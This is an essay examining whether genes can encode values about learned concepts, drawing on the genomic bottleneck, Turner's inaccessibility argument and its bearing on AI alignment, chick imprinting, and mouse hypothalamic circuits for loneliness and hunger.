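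Twin data would be more relevant to the dispute if researchers could compare pairs who had the experience that supposedly teaches a value with pairs who did not. On Byrnes's account, Alice and her twin should become alike in their authoritarianism only after they have encountered authoritarian ideas or something similar. If identical twins were equally alike without any such experience, and fraternal twins were not, that would be evidence against his explanation, but the mechanism would still be unknown. Miller himself wrote that behaviour genetics explains variation in traits and not how they develop, so a nativist who accepts all his figures must still explain what the genes build.

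## Whether genes can specify a value about a learned concept

One limit on what genes can build is how much information they carry. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each carries two bits because there are four kinds. That makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, for a brain with some 100 trillion synapses. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, worked out how much a complete list of connections would take. Picking one neuron out of 100 billion takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so recording the target of every synapse would take

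10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

This is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and the genome also has to build the rest of the body.

A very small animal's genome can hold a full list of the connections between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neuron connects to which needs only 302² ≈ 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. A mammal's genome is too small for such a list, so it has to contain rules for growing a brain instead. Zador calls this constraint the *genomic bottleneck*.

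The bottleneck limits how complex the inherited specification can be, but not how large a brain it can produce. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" will wire ten neurons or ten billion into a grid. The bottleneck also doesn't rule out elaborate innate behaviour. Zador himself thinks most animal behaviour is innate, and cites deer mice, which dig the burrows typical of their species even when raised by foster mothers of another species.

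Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much ability could pass through such a bottleneck. They started with an artificial neural network that recognizes handwritten digits and has about 600,000 connections. They then trained a smaller network, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers, to generate those connections from labels on the neurons, much as molecular tags guide growing nerve cells. A digit network built this way got 94 per cent of its answers right before any training of its own, compared with about 98 per cent after full training and 10 per cent by guessing. When the researchers shuffled the connections, the network did no better than guessing.

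The inherited skill was narrow, however. Networks that started with connections suited to digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than networks that started with random connections. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) also found that heavily compressed networks could match directly trained ones on two other tasks.

So a small genome could contain an innate ability to recognize a category. But the programmers of the digit network had decided in advance which output unit would stand for a seven, so they would have known where to attach a circuit that treated sevens as bad. A genome would lack that information for death, because nobody decides in advance which of a child's neurons will stand for it.

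### Turner's argument

In 2022 Alex Turner argued that this is a serious obstacle to innate values. He began with a problem in AI design. Suppose engineers want an AI to care about trees, and expect it to learn a concept of trees much like ours. Before training, they do not know which circuits will encode the concept or how, so they cannot write code that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are. Turner thought the same problem arises for the genome and the brain. He called it *information inaccessibility*, and his argument is roughly as follows.

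1. People acquire concepts such as death by learning.
2. Learning puts these concepts in places that the genome cannot specify in advance.
3. An inherited circuit can respond to a concept only if its wiring leads to the neurons that encode it.
4. Therefore no inherited circuit fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about death.

Genes could build a circuit that detects cute faces from the retina's signals and triggers a reward, because the nerve cells that leave the retina are in much the same place in everyone. Turner did not object to this, but he doubted that genes could build a circuit that detects thoughts about one's family, about cheating on a partner or about somebody's higher status. He concluded that genes probably specify fairly simple machinery, such as the brain's general layout, its learning rules and some rewards tied to the senses, and that values develop from this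 machinery through experience.

He made this claim while agreeing that evolution has made people good at avoiding death, and that genes help indirectly to produce every concept an adult has. He thought the argument could work even if the cortex starts with some content, though it is simplest if the cortex learns from scratch.

The locations are plausibly unpredictable, since even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) adds that chance events during development make brains vary in ways that nobody could predict from the genome alone. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes calls the same difficulty a "symbol grounding problem". He admits that one could respond by giving up the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, but he prefers to look for a way around the problem.

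According to Turner, at least one of three possibilities must be true. The genome may have overcome inaccessibility by a method that AI designers could copy, it may have done so by a method they cannot copy, or it may be unable to refer directly to most of the interesting things people think about. He favoured the third, and thought that either the first or the third would be very important for AI alignment. In the first case, designers could use the same method. In the third, people come to care about one another without such a method, so an AI might too.

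### The blind person's concept of a person

Turner considered one way genes might predict where the brain will store a concept. Perhaps everyone learns to see edges first, then shapes, then people, and the brain stores each near the one before. An inherited circuit could then find the concept of a person from its position relative to the others. He objected that someone blind from birth develops very different functional areas, so the circuit would point to the wrong place. Since blind people still care about others, he inferred that the circuit either does not exist or does not explain why people care.

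Brain imaging gives this example less support than he supposed. Arioli, Ricciardi and Cattaneo (2020), in *Social cognition in the blind brain*, pooled 17 studies of 212 people who had been blind from an early age. The tasks included listening to voices, stories or footsteps and feeling models of faces. Perceiving other people activated several regions that sighted people use when they watch someone act, although more of the activity was on the left side than in sighted participants. A direct test for regions common to the two groups found none, which the researchers attributed to the small number of studies. When they combined both groups, they found consistent activity in a region towards the back of the right temporal lobe.

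Other studies suggest that the general layout survives blindness. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, taught adults blind from birth to recognize faces from sounds that encoded pictures. The region that sighted people use to recognize faces responded more strongly to the sounds for faces than to other sounds. But blindness changes some connections. According to *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*, activity in the primary visual cortex of blind adults correlates more strongly with activity in the prefrontal cortex than with activity in areas for hearing and touch, while the reverse is true in sighted adults.

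These findings weaken Turner's example more than his argument. A region visible on a brain scan contains an enormous number of neurons, so a circuit wired to the whole region might detect that a woman is thinking about somebody, but not that she is thinking about her friend's kidney stone.

The example's logic also has a gap, because sighted children could come to care about people partly through a circuit that blind children do without, if blind children have another route to the same concern. Language may be one such route, at least to understanding people. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, found that totally blind children aged seven to ten did worse than sighted children on tests of what someone with a false belief would think, but that the size of the difference depended on the children's verbal ability.

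Turner first put the chance that evolution had found a workaround at below 4 per cent. He raised it to 8 per cent after talking to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, then lowered it to 3 per cent in August 2022, partly because of Lehrman's criticism of Lorenz. In October 2024 he raised it to 30 per cent after learning of gradient routing, a technique that lets engineers choose which part of an artificial network learns from which data. If genes can do something similar in the cortex, they could fix roughly where a certain kind of concept will end up. The tenfold rise in two years suggests that the argument depends a good deal on which mechanisms people have thought of so far.

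### Miller's reply: genes do not need to scan a brain

Geoffrey Miller objected to the whole argument. He pointed out that mutations produce slightly different brains, and the genes behind the more successful ones spread. This process doesn't require genes to locate the fear of death in an adult brain before they can code for it, just as hearts, spines and retinas evolved without any such step. Nobody fully understands how genes build even a finger, so our failure to imagine how they could code for a fear of death is no evidence that they can't.

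Miller was right about selection, but Turner had not denied any of this. Turner was asking what selection builds when it favours people who avoid death. One of his defenders contrasted the fear of death with the blink reflex. Babies can blink at birth because genes lay down the same small brainstem circuit in each generation. The heart is similar, since it forms in the same place in every normal embryo. A fear of death in the abstract appears only after a child has learned a great deal.

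In effect, Miller rejected the premise that an inherited response must be wired to a known place. He thought that genes, together with the environments that recur in every generation, can produce the same result through some process too complicated to describe. This is possible, but without a description of that process, Turner's conclusion about circuits largely stands. Miller's reply does rule out a stronger conclusion that a reader might mistakenly draw, that evolution could not have made people afraid of death.

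Miller also thought that the difficulty of wiring a brain can't have constrained evolution much, because animals respond so reliably to whatever matters for their survival and reproduction. Turner answered that we would not notice the failures. He imagined frogs that learn to recognize a dangerous undercurrent with no particular look, sound or smell. Selection might be unable to give the frogs an innate fear of the undercurrent itself, and might instead make them avoid the kind of water where it tends to occur. A biologist who saw how well the frogs coped with everything else would not think to count the missing fear as a failure.

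One reader suggested a test that does not depend on knowing the mechanism. If a gene's only effect were to change how its carriers think about seeking power, that would show that genes can control behaviour at the level of that concept. But proving that a gene has only one effect would be very hard, and the evidence so far is not encouraging. For instance, the variants that predict neuroticism are also associated with priorities all around Schwartz's circle.

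### Picking out a concept by examples

Another reader thought a circuit could find a concept without having its address in advance. Suppose the genome carried the equivalent of a few rough pictures of trees. After the brain had learned about trees, an inherited process could connect itself to whichever neurons responded most strongly to those pictures. The pictures would only have to distinguish the right neurons from the others, not define a tree precisely. They need not take up much of the genome. The 2,000 numbers behind the digit network, at 32 bits each, would fit into 8 kilobytes.

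The reader thought that even death could be picked out in this way, as the thing that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to do anything. A handful of examples leaves a concept's boundaries open, which would also explain why people disagree about unusual cases. For example, people who believe in ghosts may still agree with everyone else that a dead lion cannot kill them.

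Turner replied that illness and unconsciousness are learned concepts too, so the genome would first have to find those. Quintin Pope added that adults often have to tell children that death is bad and not just a long sleep. If children inherited an aversion to the concept, he argued, they should feel it as soon as they understood what death was. Pope also doubted that fear of death needs a special explanation. He would hate his arm to turn into a balloon animal, although evolution never prepared anyone for that, because he can foresee what he would lose. The reader accepted that the fear of death might come from other fears in this way, but still thought that examples could attach at least some of those fears to concepts.

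The reader accepts that concepts are learned and that their positions are unpredictable, but denies that inherited wiring therefore cannot connect to them. The argument is convincing for things with a typical look, sound or smell. If it is right, Turner's conclusion holds only for more abstract concepts. But the reader did not show that any brain carries out such a search. There is much better evidence for a related process in young birds.

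### How a chick comes to follow a red box

A third reader proposed that evolution solved the problem through what he called *proxy matching*. Genes build a simple detector, the proxy, for something that usually accompanies the thing that matters. Early in life, the detector guides a learning circuit, which then takes over. His main example was *filial imprinting*, in which newly hatched chicks, ducklings and goslings become attached to their mother. A chick has to stay close to one particular hen, but its genome cannot contain a description of her.

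Chicks have some preferences before they learn anything about their mother. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, reviews experiments in which newly hatched chicks approached a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild relative of the domestic chicken, attracted mainly by features of its head and neck. This preference does not appear in chicks left undisturbed in a dark incubator, but a little handling is enough to bring it out. It is very imprecise, since the chicks also approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, a predator. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* lists other features that attract chicks, including the colour red and movement that starts by itself.

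The chick then learns what its companion looks like. Fifteen minutes with a rotating red box, lit from inside, will make a chick prefer that box to a blue cylinder for at least two days, and a chick that starts with the cylinder comes to prefer the cylinder. With longer exposure, chicks can learn much finer distinctions. After four 50-minute sessions with a lifelike model fowl, they can tell it from another with similar plumage. Chicks learn this way mostly during a sensitive period in the first days after hatching.

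The inborn preference and the learned one depend on different mechanisms. Chicks do not imprint if surgeons have removed the IMM, a small forebrain area that appears to store what they learn, from both sides of the brain. They still prefer face-like objects, which is how researchers discovered the inborn preference, according to *Visual Imprinting in Birds*. Conversely, *Embryonic Exposure to Valproic Acid Impairs Social Predispositions of Newly-Hatched Chicks* reports that a drug given before hatching weakened the inborn preferences but left imprinting intact.

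Another experiment suggests that the learned part is very flexible. Researchers stimulated the IMM of chicks with electrical pulses, at either 1.5 or 4.5 per second, for a total of five hours. When the chicks later saw flashing lights, they approached the one that flashed at the rate of their own stimulation. The circuits that make a chick approach its mother can apparently use almost any pattern stored in the IMM, including an artificial one.

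Byrnes has sketched how an inherited drive could use such learning. During the sensitive period, a crude detector in the midbrain responds to anything roughly mother-like. Its response acts as a teaching signal for a learning circuit, which adjusts its connections until the current view produces a strong output. After the sensitive period, the connections stop changing. Genes determine where the circuit's output goes, though not what it learns to recognize. An inherited circuit for following can therefore be wired to that output without the genome having to locate the concept of this particular mother.

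Byrnes calls the sketch plausible but says he has not read enough of the research to know if it is correct. The experiments on chicks support it only in part. Chicks imprint on boxes, so the teaching signal cannot depend on detecting a head and neck. A movement detector might supply the signal instead. McCabe describes a simpler possibility, in which the inborn preference merely draws the chick towards living things, and the chick then learns about whatever is in front of it. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* notes that chicks form stronger preferences for objects they were already inclined to approach, which either account could explain.

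The learning also ends less neatly than in the sketch. A chick that spends time with a different object the next day loses some of its preference for the first. Sleep affects the preference too. In one study, experimenters let some chicks rest undisturbed in the hours after training and interrupted the sleep of others. The undisturbed chicks later directed 85 per cent of their approach to the familiar object, while the others directed only 56 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that indicates no preference.

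Imprinting's failures are the best evidence that it relies on a proxy. Goslings without their mother will follow a boot or a box. If their genes had somehow located the concept of a mother, they should not follow a boot. A crude detector would make this kind of mistake, but rarely in nature, where the large moving thing beside a newly hatched gosling is almost always its mother.

Humans may rely on a similar proxy to avoid incest. People are rarely attracted to those they grew up with, but relatives who grew up apart often don't develop this aversion to each other. The brain therefore seems to respond to childhood familiarity, which usually accompanies kinship, rather than to kinship itself.

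Turner was unimpressed by the example of imprinting. He said that a chick can see its mother, so her appearance was never inaccessible. He asked what proxy could pick out the thought that someone is cheating you. For jealousy, the reader had suggested that some inherited circuits first attach attraction to a particular person, and that others then respond to signs of interest between that person and a rival, such as smiles, gazes and touches. This is a guess, and nobody has worked it out in nearly as much detail as imprinting in chicks.

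Even so, imprinting counts strongly against the premise that an inherited response needs wiring to neurons in a known position, because the learned circuit can form the connection itself. Part of Turner's conclusion remains. For genes to specify a value about a learned concept, the concept must be accompanied, at some stage of life, by something an inherited detector can pick up. An attachment to a friend could begin this way, because she has a face and a voice. It is harder to see what would accompany a concept such as hypocrisy.

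### Kulveit's reply: targets inside the body

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thought that Turner had looked for inherited signals in the wrong place. Long before animals had a cortex, they sought food, avoided danger and reproduced, using chemical and nervous systems that kept the body within certain limits. When brains capable of more elaborate learning evolved, genes only had to connect the new learning system to these older controls through *interoception* (the sense of the body's internal state), rather than define food or danger again in terms of learned concepts.

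For hunger, genes would set the target of not being hungry, and older parts of the body and brain already determine what counts as hunger. The learning system receives the hunger signal along with everything else and learns to predict it. It thereby learns that bread, fridges and restaurants affect hunger, and the person begins to seek them out, even though genes never refer to any of these things. Kulveit describes the process in terms of active inference, a theory in which the brain acts to make certain predictions come true.

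Fear could work the same way. Thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon produces some of the bodily changes that go with real danger, and people plan to avoid situations where they expect to feel those changes. People learn the concept of an armed man and its connection with fear, but the bodily reaction is innate.

Kulveit accepts that the genome cannot specify where a concept will be. Like the reader who proposed proxies, he denies that it has to, because a system that learns to predict bodily signals will connect its concepts to them. He also adds internal bodily states to the things a proxy can detect. Turner's clearest examples came from the eyes, but the inside of the body has predictable wiring too, and older systems have already done a good deal of processing on its signals. Hunger, for example, sums up many separate facts about the body, and no single sense organ could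 detect it.

Turner agreed that he should have discussed these older systems. But he still asked for evidence that they give genes access to abstract ideas, and he did not see how they would make love for one's family easier to explain. Kulveit was unsure whether to call the access he described direct or indirect. If it is indirect, he and Turner disagree less than they seemed to, because Turner had always accepted that genes influence values indirectly.

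The reply is strongest for hunger, thirst, pain and sex, where the body provides a fairly specific signal. Many bodily signals are ambiguous. A racing heart may accompany fear, excitement or running for a bus, so it is weak evidence about which thought to credit or blame. Concern for another person is also hard to explain. When the woman hears about her friend's kidney stone, nothing has happened to her own body that would normally cause distress. Once the news produces some bodily reaction, her brain can learn to predict it and she will have a reason to act, but Kulveit's account does not explain why her friend's pain should produce that reaction.

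## Finding the brain circuits that generate and activate drives

If news of a friend's pain produces a bodily reaction, something in the brain has to trigger it. Byrnes thinks such circuits are mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, the main parts of what he calls the Steering Subsystem. He assigns nearly everything else in the brain to the Learning Subsystem, including the cortex, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and hippocampus.

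According to *Two subsystems*, the early outputs of the Learning Subsystem may only make an animal twitch, but they improve as signals from the Steering Subsystem correct them. Byrnes compares the Steering Subsystem to business logic, the part of a company's software that handles particular cases, such as which extra form a California tax return needs. The genome's version would include rules for vomiting and for goosebumps in the cold. Another rule might make an underfed animal feel hungry, start rewarding its cortex for finding food, and reduce the energy it puts into growth and fertility.

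An inherited rule needs an inherited way to detect when it applies. A dark shape that expands in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a bird of prey, and mice run from it. Byrnes argues that the genome can't use the visual cortex to spot the shape, because of the inaccessibility problem Turner described. But mammals have another visual system in the midbrain, the superior colliculus, and genes can wire a detector there directly to an escape circuit. Taste and smell also reach the two subsystems by separate routes.

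The division resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which humans have a reptilian brain underneath newer layers. Byrnes rejects that theory's account of evolution, because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple versions of both subsystems, and fruit flies seem to have them too. He also places the drives behind love and guilt in the Steering Subsystem along with hunger, so his division doesn't separate base urges from noble ones.

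### Counting types of neuron

The best anatomical evidence for the division comes from catalogues of the cells in the mouse brain. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, measured gene activity in about 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 places in the brain. They grouped nuclei with similar activity and kept splitting the groups as long as at least three genes distinguished the new groups. This gave 4,998 cell types, 97 per cent of them neurons. The midbrain was the most diverse, followed by the hypothalamus and the lower parts of the brainstem. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, found 5,322 types in a separate survey, and again the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had the most.

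The cortex has far more neurons than the hypothalamus and brainstem, but fewer types of cell. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, use Byrnes's division to explain why. The cortex can use much the same kinds of cell for vision, language and mathematics, because what each area does depends mostly on its inputs. To learn more, it needs more copies of those cells. Swallowing, by contrast, requires dozens of muscles in the head to contract in the right order without letting food into the airway, and a circuit that arranges this is no use for anything else. Chen and Macosko think the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of such specialized circuits, each with its own types of cell.

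They express the contrast as a power law relating the number of cell types in a region to its number of neurons:

types = k × neurons^b

Here k is a constant, and b is the slope of the line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Chen and Macosko put b below 1 for the learning regions and above 1 for the steering regions. To use invented values as an example, a region with ten times as many neurons has 10^0.3 ≈ 2 times as many types if b is 0.3, and 10^1.2 ≈ 16 times as many if b is 1.2.

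One would expect this pattern if evolution had built many separate rules into the hypothalamus and brainstem, but it doesn't show what the rules are about. Many of the cell types may serve breathing or swallowing and have nothing to do with what an animal cares about. Chen and Macosko took the idea of the two subsystems from Byrnes and thank him for help with the writing, so their paper is not independent support for that idea.

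Some of Yao and colleagues' results fit the explanation less well. Chen and Macosko describe cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem as highly discrete, but Yao and colleagues found that these types differ from one another in fewer genes than cortical types do. A single area of cortex also contains more types than many of the small nuclei in the hypothalamus. The deep regions still have more types overall because each nucleus tends to have its own, whereas neighbouring areas of cortex share many of theirs. Yao and colleagues suspect that the deep types have changed little during evolution because survival depends on them, while Chen and Macosko think evolution keeps adding new ones.

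Evidence from primates is more limited. *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* cites a human brain atlas in which an especially varied class of neurons was most common in the midbrain, thalamus and hindbrain. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* sampled only small parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem, so it can't show how diverse those regions are.

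### From cell types to a drive

To show that particular cells produce a drive, experimenters have to switch them on and off and see whether the animal's behaviour changes. Hunger is the standard example. AgRP neurons, named after a substance they release, lie in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus. *From Reductionism Toward Integration* reports that adult mice stopped eating and died after researchers destroyed these neurons. When researchers stimulated the neurons instead, well-fed mice ate as if they were starving.

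The same neurons seem to have several other effects. *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states* reviews experiments in which injecting AgRP into the brain suppressed sex hormones, dulled pain and made animals move around more. These effects are quite close to the rule Byrnes imagined for an underfed animal. But both sides already accept that hunger is innate, so a circuit for a social drive would be more relevant to their dispute.

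### The need for company

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, studied the drive for social contact by separating adult female mice from the sisters they lived with. They left out males because males tend to fight or mate after isolation. Each mouse spent up to five days alone and then ten minutes with a sister. The longer she had been alone, the more time she spent in contact, though isolation beyond five days had no further effect. An hour together satisfied the need built up over five days. Isolated mice were no more anxious than others and no more interested in objects, so isolation hadn't simply made them restless. All six strains tested showed the effect, but it was much stronger in some than in others.

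The researchers then used miniature microscopes to watch neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus. Some neurons, which they called isolation neurons, were active while a mouse was alone. These stopped firing soon after a companion arrived and started again when the researchers took the companion away. Other neurons, called reunion neurons, were silent during isolation and became active when the mice met. Mice whose isolation neurons were more active sought more contact afterwards. Neither food nor being hung by the tail produced the same pattern.

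To test whether these neurons caused the behaviour, Liu and colleagues gave them light-sensitive proteins and controlled their activity with light from an optical fibre.

| Neurons | Effect of switching them on | Effect of switching them off |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation neurons | Mice that already had company sought more contact. Mice avoided the chamber where it happened. | Isolated mice sought less contact. |
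| Reunion neurons | Isolated mice sought less contact. Mice preferred the chamber where it happened. | Isolated mice did not seek more contact. |

The isolation neurons seem to produce an unpleasant need and not just a set of movements. When researchers stimulated them before a companion arrived, the mouse later sought more contact, and longer stimulation had a larger effect. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands* describes older experiments in which Masserman stimulated the hypothalamus in cats and produced emotional displays that ended as soon as the current did. Cats that were drinking milk mostly kept drinking. He concluded that the displays were mechanical, with no more feeling behind them than a muscle twitch. The mice's avoidance and their later search for company are harder to dismiss as mechanical.

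Switching off the reunion neurons should have left the mice unsatisfied for longer, but it did not, which is a weak point. Liu and colleagues suggest that their method missed some of these neurons, or that the brain has other ways of registering that a mouse has had enough company.

They also found that reunion neurons connect directly to isolation neurons. About 80 per cent of the reunion neurons release a chemical that inhibits other cells, which would explain why the isolation neurons fall silent when a companion arrives. The isolation neurons send signals to several brain regions. When the researchers stimulated only the connection to the lateral habenula, a region involved in unpleasant experiences, mice avoided the place where they were stimulated but were no more sociable. Stimulating the connection to the arcuate nucleus made them eat less without making them avoid anything. Isolation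 also activated cells that release the hormone oxytocin. Boosting those cells during isolation increased later contact, and blocking oxytocin's receptors reduced it. Loneliness may therefore be several reactions with a common cause.

### How a mouse detects company

The hypothalamus needs some signal that another mouse is present, and touch seems to be part of it. Liu and colleagues separated sisters with a perforated divider that let them hear and smell each other but not touch properly. After three days, the sisters sought as much contact as mice that had been completely alone. Blind and sighted mice of the same strain also behaved alike. But when a drug dulled the mice's sense of touch, they took longer to be satisfied by a reunion. Mice that lacked certain touch-sensitive nerve cells reacted less to isolation.

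The researchers then tested the effect of touch without a companion. The idea came from Harry Harlow, whose infant monkeys clung to a soft cloth "mother" rather than a wire one. Isolated mice ran 30 times through a tunnel that was either bare or lined with soft cloth. Mice from the cloth tunnel sought less contact with a companion afterwards, while the bare tunnel made no difference. Running through the cloth tunnel also reduced activity in more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons and increased it in about 35 per cent of the reunion neurons.

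The cloth can stand in for company in these mice, much as a boot can stand in for a gosling's mother. Their circuit responds to gentle touch, which in a mouse's ordinary life usually comes from other mice, so it does not need a concept of another mouse. The nerves that carry touch follow a predictable route, so genes can connect them to the hypothalamus. Touch may not be the only cue even in mice, since one of the strains that Liu and colleagues studied showed no preference for the cloth tunnel.

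This is an unusually complete account of what activates a social drive and what ends it, but it doesn't establish that the need is unlearned. The mice had grown up with companions, so they could have learned to associate soft touch with warmth and milk. The differences between strains make some genetic influence likely. Stimulating or silencing the same genetically defined type of cell also had similar effects in two strains, as would be expected if the circuit were inherited. A stronger test would be to raise mice with as little gentle touch as possible and see whether their isolation neurons still respond to it, though a negative result would be ambiguous, as in other deprivation experiments.

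### Different effects in males and females

Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior*, studied the same part of the hypothalamus and got a more complicated result. They kept female mice alone for three days and then introduced an unfamiliar female for half an hour. Isolated females investigated the visitor more than group-housed females did, and there was more ultrasonic calling. Eleven of the 13 isolated females mounted the visitor, compared with none of the 12 group-housed females.

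Some preoptic neurons became active in isolated females after such a visit, but not in isolated females without a visitor. Temporarily silencing these neurons reduced investigation, calling and mounting, whereas killing them reduced only mounting. Stimulating them in group-housed females encouraged investigation and calling, but only one of nine females mounted a visitor. Zhao and colleagues think other circuits may partly compensate once the neurons are permanently gone. If so, a drive may normally depend on a circuit even if it survives the loss of that circuit.

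Isolation affected males differently. Isolated males investigated visitors of either sex more than group-housed males did, but they mounted and called more only if the visitor was female. Only meetings with females activated the preoptic neurons, and silencing these neurons reduced mounting without affecting investigation or calling. Part of this difference may come from the method, which labels whatever neurons are active during an encounter. The males had spent more of the encounter mounting, so the researchers may have labelled mostly neurons involved in mounting.

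The neurons in this study are probably not Liu and colleagues' reunion neurons, whose activity makes isolated mice seek less contact. A small part of the hypothalamus apparently contains some cells that promote social behaviour and others that end it. It's also doubtful that "the need for company" is a single drive, if its effects depend so much on which animal is isolated and which animal it then meets.

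Longer isolation also does not always make a mouse more sociable. *Extended amygdala orchestrates social motivation in socially isolated mice* (Grammer, Dryer and colleagues, 2026) found that prolonged isolation made young mice fearful of others and less motivated to approach them. The adult females in Zhao and colleagues' study were still unusually interested in visitors after 17 days alone, so age at isolation may matter.

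### How one circuit can produce different priorities

An innate drive, such as the mice's need for company, need not be active all the time. The bodily state behind one drive can also change how an animal responds to something different. Female mice that have never mated usually ignore pups or look after them. Cao, Ammari and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*, found that about 60 per cent attacked pups after several hours without food. Access to food reduced the aggression.

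AgRP neurons were responsible for hungry mice attacking pups. Stimulating these neurons' connections to the medial preoptic area for half an hour made every well-fed mouse in a small group attack pups. AgRP activity normally drops when a hungry mouse detects food, but it rose when hungry mice investigated pups, so they did not seem to be mistaking pups for food. Hunger also did not make them more likely to attack adult mice or prey.

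The proportion of hungry mice that attacked ranged from 32 to 70 per cent over the reproductive cycle, depending on the balance between the hormones progesterone and oestradiol. When the researchers removed a receptor for oestradiol from the preoptic area, every hungry mouse attacked. But these mice were not aggressive before they went hungry, so removing the receptor was not enough by itself to cause aggression.

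The same circuit can produce tolerance of pups in well-fed females and hostility in many hungry ones, so a naturalist who saw females in only one of these conditions might conclude that the behavior was innate. Anyone who proposes an innate concern for others should therefore say how it changes when a person is hungry, frightened or exhausted. Otherwise, a failure to help could look like evidence that the concern does not exist.

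Even the direction of these effects can be hard to predict. Isolated mice lost weight in Liu and colleagues' study but ate more in *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation*. *Balancing acts* describes neurons in another part of the hypothalamus that respond to leptin, a hormone released by body fat. Activating them reduced eating in moderately hungry mice, but not in very hungry ones, and made little difference in full mice.

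Some changes in drives last much longer than the effect of a missed meal. Chen and Macosko point out that puberty, body fat and social dominance alter the strength of competing drives. They compare this to changing the value of a variable in a computer program rather than rewriting the program. Puberty could work this way if hormones make an existing circuit more responsive, so that the person becomes attracted to people and objects that left them indifferent as a child. A nativist who explains a late-developing desire this way has to identify the circuit and the hormonal signal.

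The comparison with a variable is slightly too simple, though. Chen and Macosko cite a study of leptin rewiring the brain's feeding circuits and another in which experience strengthened connections in the hypothalamus. The Steering Subsystem evidently does some learning, though much less than the cortex.

### Evidence from people

Researchers cannot use light-sensitive proteins to test whether activating particular neurons makes people lonely, so the nearest human evidence on isolation comes from brain scans. *Separable dorsal raphe dopamine projections mimic the facets of a loneliness-like state* cites a study in which people's midbrains responded more strongly to social stimuli after ten hours alone. This resembles what happens in mice, but scans can't distinguish types of neuron, so nobody knows whether the human midbrain and hypothalamus contain the same circuit.

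Surgeons sometimes stimulate the brain directly while treating patients. Chen and Macosko cite cases in which stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair, shame, extreme generosity or déjà vu. Shame is especially interesting because it seems to require ideas about how other people see us. But these cases are few, and the patients were already ill. The paper Chen and Macosko cite for generosity is about dopamine in Parkinson's disease, and drugs that act on dopamine can change a patient's motives without brain stimulation. Déjà vu is a feeling of familiarity rather than a drive.

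Stimulating parts of Byrnes's Learning Subsystem can produce strong emotions too. In *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation*, stimulation at seven electrode contacts in three patients produced depression. Four of the contacts were in the hippocampus and three were in the insula, which is part of the cortex. *Visceral and emotional responses to direct electrical stimulations of the cortex* cites a study of the temporal lobe in which 84 per cent of the emotional responses were fear, mostly from stimulating the amygdala and hippocampus. In *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation*, two patients felt euphoric during stimulation of the amygdala, and one laughed and said he "could do this all day".

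Byrnes can reply that these regions send signals to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which then produce the emotion, much as pressing a doorbell makes a noise elsewhere in the house. But someone who thinks emotions arise in the cortex can make the same reply, since the hypothalamus also sends signals there. Stimulating a region can show that it belongs to the network that produces an emotion, but can't by itself show which part of the network is innate.

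### Inherited structure in the cortex

The cortex is also involved in social needs in mice. *Modulation of social valence* reports that activity in the insular cortex during isolation affected how much a mouse later preferred company. This doesn't contradict Byrnes, who expects learned circuits to influence nearly everything an animal does. Evidence that the cortex inherits something more specific than an ability to learn would be a more serious problem for his view.

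The cortex certainly inherits some structure. The proportions of different cells vary from one area to another, and the region that sighted people use for faces responds to faces in people who have never seen one. Chen and Macosko treat the variation in cells as settings that adapt the same learning method to different kinds of input. This is plausible, but any inherited feature found in the cortex could be labeled a "setting". To keep the claim testable, Byrnes needs to say what would count against it, such as a cortical circuit that treats a particular outcome as good or bad before the animal could have learned about it.

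Panksepp's rats still played after losing the cortex soon after birth, so at least one social drive can develop without it. Even so, the division between cortical and subcortical roles is probably better treated as a difference of degree. The hypothalamus and brainstem are good places to start looking for innate drives because experimenters have found several there, but this does not rule out finding one in the cortex.

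### From company to friendship

A need for company could be part of friendship. Liu and colleagues' isolated mice were less drawn to strangers than usual, which suggests they wanted their old companions back. People may be similar. *Hormonal and Behavioral Consequences of Social Isolation and Loneliness* describes brain scans in which lonelier people showed more activity in a reward area when they looked at people they were close to.

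But the mouse circuit doesn't explain most of what happens when the woman hears about her friend's kidney stone. They are talking on the telephone, so they can't touch, and hearing a sister behind a divider did nothing to satisfy an isolated mouse. If humans have a similar circuit, either it must respond to other signals, or the woman must have learned to associate a voice with the signals it does respond to.

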